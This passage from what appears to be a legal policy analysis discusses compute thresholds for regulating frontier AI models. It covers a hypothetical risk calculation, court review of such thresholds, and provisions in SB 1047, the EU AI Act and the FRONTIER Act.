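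A proxy threshold also differs from a risk limit. The Office can use a threshold of 10^26 operations to choose which models to examine, but the threshold doesn't measure how dangerous they are or specify what the developer must do about it. A ban on training above some amount of compute would be a real limit, and its main drawback would be the lost benefits of models that nobody built. The Office would have to estimate those benefits, which is no easier than estimating the risk.

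Suppose 40 models exceed the threshold, and tests find that 20 of them could help with a mass attack. Of 200 models below the threshold, 4 could do the same. Examining the 20 harmless models above the threshold at $500,000 each would waste $10 million, which is small compared with the rule's other costs. Missing the 4 dangerous models below it matters far more. If each of the 4 has a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, together they carry 20 times as much risk as the 20 dangerous models above the threshold would at a limit of 1 in 100,000 each.

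In court, the Office would need only informed judgment to defend 10^26 against a company whose model used slightly more, as with the 5 percent trading threshold in *Investment Company Institute*. It would be harder to explain why the threshold left out the four small models, because the Office's own evidence would show that the proxy missed most of the remaining risk. The Office could keep the threshold and add a second test based on capability. Similarly, the first version of SB 1047 also covered models expected to perform as well as those trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it also lets regulators designate models trained with less.

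The three kinds of threshold can work together, much as Koessler and colleagues suggested. The Office would use computing power or an early capability test to decide which models need full testing. The full tests would show whether safeguards fail in more than 1 of 2,000 attempts, and the Office would use the risk limit to justify that rate. An opponent could challenge any of the three thresholds, but the Office could fix one without redoing the others.

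Congress could protect the computing threshold from such challenges by writing it into the statute, since courts don't review statutes for being arbitrary and capricious. But then only Congress could change the number, unless it gave an agency that power. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its threshold of 10^26 but not lower it. The bill also says that the threshold should cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in training efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower it. An official who could only raise the threshold could exempt the harmless large models but couldn't use it to cover the four dangerous small ones.
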